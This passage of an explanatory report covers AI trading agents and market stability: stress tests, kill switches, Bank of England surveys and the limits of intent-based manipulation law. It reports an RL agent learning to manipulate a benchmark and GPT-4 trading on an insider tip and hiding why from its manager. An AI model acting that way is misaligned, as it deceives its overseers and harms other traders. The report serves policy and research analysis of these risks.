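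The required tests have a similar gap. One EU stress test requires firms to run their systems with twice the highest number of messages they handled in the previous six months. This shows whether the systems can handle the volume, but not how a model would react to a fall in prices unlike any in its training data. Hall, who sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued in 2024 for tests that search for inputs that make a model behave harmfully, because neural networks can't be relied on to respond smoothly to changes in their inputs. He also wanted firms to repeat the tests, since a model's reactions can change as it learns.

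Hall said in his speech that trading algorithms must have stop-loss limits, human oversight and a kill switch, but he also warned that similar stop-loss rules at many firms can produce waves of selling. The risk may depend on what the limit makes the program do. In the simulations, a limit that only stopped an agent from trading was much safer than one that made it sell.

### The Bank of England's position

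The Bank of England has discussed these risks publicly in more detail than most central banks, and has sounded more worried over time. In October 2025, Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He said the Bank's job was to watch whether AI use grew as expected and whether the Bank had missed something. In January 2026, the committee criticised what it called a "wait-and-see approach" by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK markets, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

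The Bank disagreed. In a letter published that April, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden told the committee that the Bank was working with foreign partners to simulate AI agents, focusing on herding that could deepen a sell-off (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had concluded on 1 April that firms weren't yet using advanced AI in ways that posed a systemic risk, but that this could change quickly.

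In *Agents of change*, a 30 June speech, Breeden (2026) described Logos, a project whose partners are Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. The project puts agents built on language models into a simulated market to find out which parts of an agent's design cause herding. Breeden gave no results. She said the work could also explore whether agents' goals could include public policy aims, and whether authorities need an emergency shut-off, or something like a circuit breaker, to restrict or halt all trading if malfunctioning AI set off a crash.

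She was raising a question, not announcing a plan. She said trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, and her most pressing concern was cyber attacks. But she thought it unrealistic to rely on a person approving everything an agent does.

#### How much are firms using agents?

The best recent figures come from a survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October 2026. Of the firms that answered in full, 80% used AI agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the figures for more independent agents: 46% of firms had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Only 105 firms gave full answers, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), so 2% is about two firms.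 The survey also covers financial services generally, so some of these agents may do work that can't crash a market, such as handling complaints.

In November 2026 Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Two weeks later the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) stated that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, whether alone or in groups. The committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, but wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority.

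The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* described how hedge funds cut their borrowing after conflict began in the Middle East, which amplified moves in UK government bond yields. Like the forced selling on crypto exchanges, this kind of amplification needs borrowed money but no machine learning.

#### What would an emergency shut-off do?

Breeden's speech does not specify whether a shut-off would halt all trading or only trading by AI programs. A halt to all trading would be a circuit breaker with a different trigger, and it could have the same magnet effect. Stopping only AI programs would require a legal definition of an AI program, and could make things worse.

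Removing AI programs from a falling market can stop the fall or make it worse. Suppose traders want to sell 1,000 shares and buy 800. If AI programs account for 700 of the sales and 480 of the purchases, removing them leaves 300 to sell and 320 to buy, and the fall stops. If they account for 500 of the sales and 640 of the purchases, removing them leaves 500 to sell and only 160 to buy. Regulators would have to know within minutes which case they were in. In May 2010, many firms' programs paused at the same time, and some shares traded at one cent.

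It is also unclear who would decide that a model was faulty. A wave of selling after accurate bad news can look just like one after a forged report. A shut-off in London wouldn't apply to a program trading the same asset in New York, and a firm whose program stopped halfway through a set of offsetting trades could be left with a large risk it never meant to hold. The Bank hasn't settled these points in any of its statements up to November 2026. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the Treasury Committee in October that the regulator wasn't yet asking for new powers over AI, though it plans to extend its reporting rules to serious AI failures and near misses. Reports of near misses would at least give regulators some real cases to use in designing a shut-off.

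### Manipulation that nobody ordered

Halts and limits restrict all trading, while the law against manipulation is meant to punish only people who abuse the market. In the US, that law depends heavily on intent. The spoofing law forbids placing an order "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". A trader who cancels because the price has changed has done nothing wrong, even if the orders look the same as a spoofer's.

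Prosecutors have usually relied on what people wrote or said to show intent. A jury convicted Michael Coscia of spoofing in 2015. The programmer he had hired to build his trading software testified that Coscia had wanted some orders to act "like a decoy". When such evidence is missing, cases can fail. The CFTC accused the trading firm DRW of bidding to raise the settlement price of a contract it owned. A judge ruled for DRW in 2018, finding that the firm had sincerely believed the contract was worth more and had been willing to trade at the prices it bid.

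A firm that trains a program by reinforcement learning may tell it only to earn as much as possible. If the program learns to manipulate the market, investigators won't find an instruction to do so or a programmer who can testify about decoy orders. Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman discuss this problem in *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?* Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman reported an example from a simulated market in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (2023). A benchmark is a published figure, such as an average of the day's trades, that determines what other contracts pay. Only one simulated trader held contracts tied to the benchmark. The researchers trained its strategy with deep reinforcement learning and included the value of those contracts in its reward.

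The program learned to trade in a way that moved the benchmark. It earned less from its trades than it would have by trading normally, but it more than made up the difference on its contracts. The traders in the market lost money overall, as would anyone on the other side of the contracts.

Unlike the provocation trades described earlier, this strategy doesn't need followers. Suppose a program owns 1,000 contracts that each pay the day's average price. If it loses $50 buying and reselling the underlying asset but raises the average by 20 cents, it gains $200 on the contracts and is $150 ahead. It doesn't have to cancel orders or spread false news. The purchases are real, and an observer would have to see the contracts held elsewhere to know why they were worth making.

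The experiment shows that a program can learn to manipulate a market when its reward includes the payoff. This is less surprising than if it had learned to do so by accident. But a bank that never considered manipulation could still build such a reward by training one program to maximise the profit of a whole trading desk, including its contracts.

The Federal Reserve (2025) warned that trading programs could end up manipulating markets or tacitly colluding simply by maximising profit, and Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr repeated the concern in November 2026 (CNA, *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*). In his 2024 speech, Hall considered a more extreme case, in which a program learns that unstable markets are the most profitable and so acts to make shocks larger. Such a program might behave normally until a shock arrived.

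#### What could replace intent?

One option is to hold a firm liable for recklessness if it ignored an obvious risk that its program would manipulate prices, for instance because its own tests had shown the program doing so. Some US rules against deceptive trading already allow liability for recklessness. But a firm that never runs such tests has less evidence of the risk, so the law would need to treat a failure to test as reckless in itself.

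Regulators can also judge trading by its effects. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation already covers trading that gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. A regulator can impose a civil penalty without proving intent, though criminal punishment still requires that proof. The regulator still has to decide which signals are misleading.

Hall argued that if a firm chooses a complex model over a simpler one, the manager is responsible for any harm caused by the difference between them. He also suggested training the models on the regulators' rule book, then testing whether they value compliance or only avoid getting caught. The second possibility is realistic, because when Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) gave GPT-4 the role of a stock trader under pressure to perform, it sometimes traded on an insider tip and then hid the reason from its manager.

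The main objection to liability without intent is that honest trading often looks like manipulation. Any large purchase moves the price, and market makers cancel most of their orders. Suppose one large round trip in 1,000 is manipulative, and a test based on effects catches 95% of those but also flags 2% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 round trips, it would flag about one manipulative trade and 20 honest ones. If every flag led to a fine, firms would avoid large trades and offer less liquidity, which would raise the loop gain that regulators are trying to lower. It would make more sense for a flag to start an investigation, in which the firm has to explain the trade and show how it tested the program.

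Bathaee, in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), objects that strict liability, which ignores fault, would discourage innovation and keep smaller firms out. He prefers a sliding scale that would require the usual proof of intent when people supervise a program or can understand its decisions, and loosen that requirement as the program becomes more independent or more opaque. This would give firms a reason to keep their programs understandable. A pure intent test creates the opposite incentive, because the less a firm knows about its program's strategy, the harder it is to convict.

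Courts could also make a firm hand back what its program earned from a manipulated price, without accusing anyone of a crime. This would remove much of the reason to deploy such a program. It wouldn't fully compensate the victims, because their losses can exceed the manipulator's gain, and it would deter little if regulators rarely noticed the trades.
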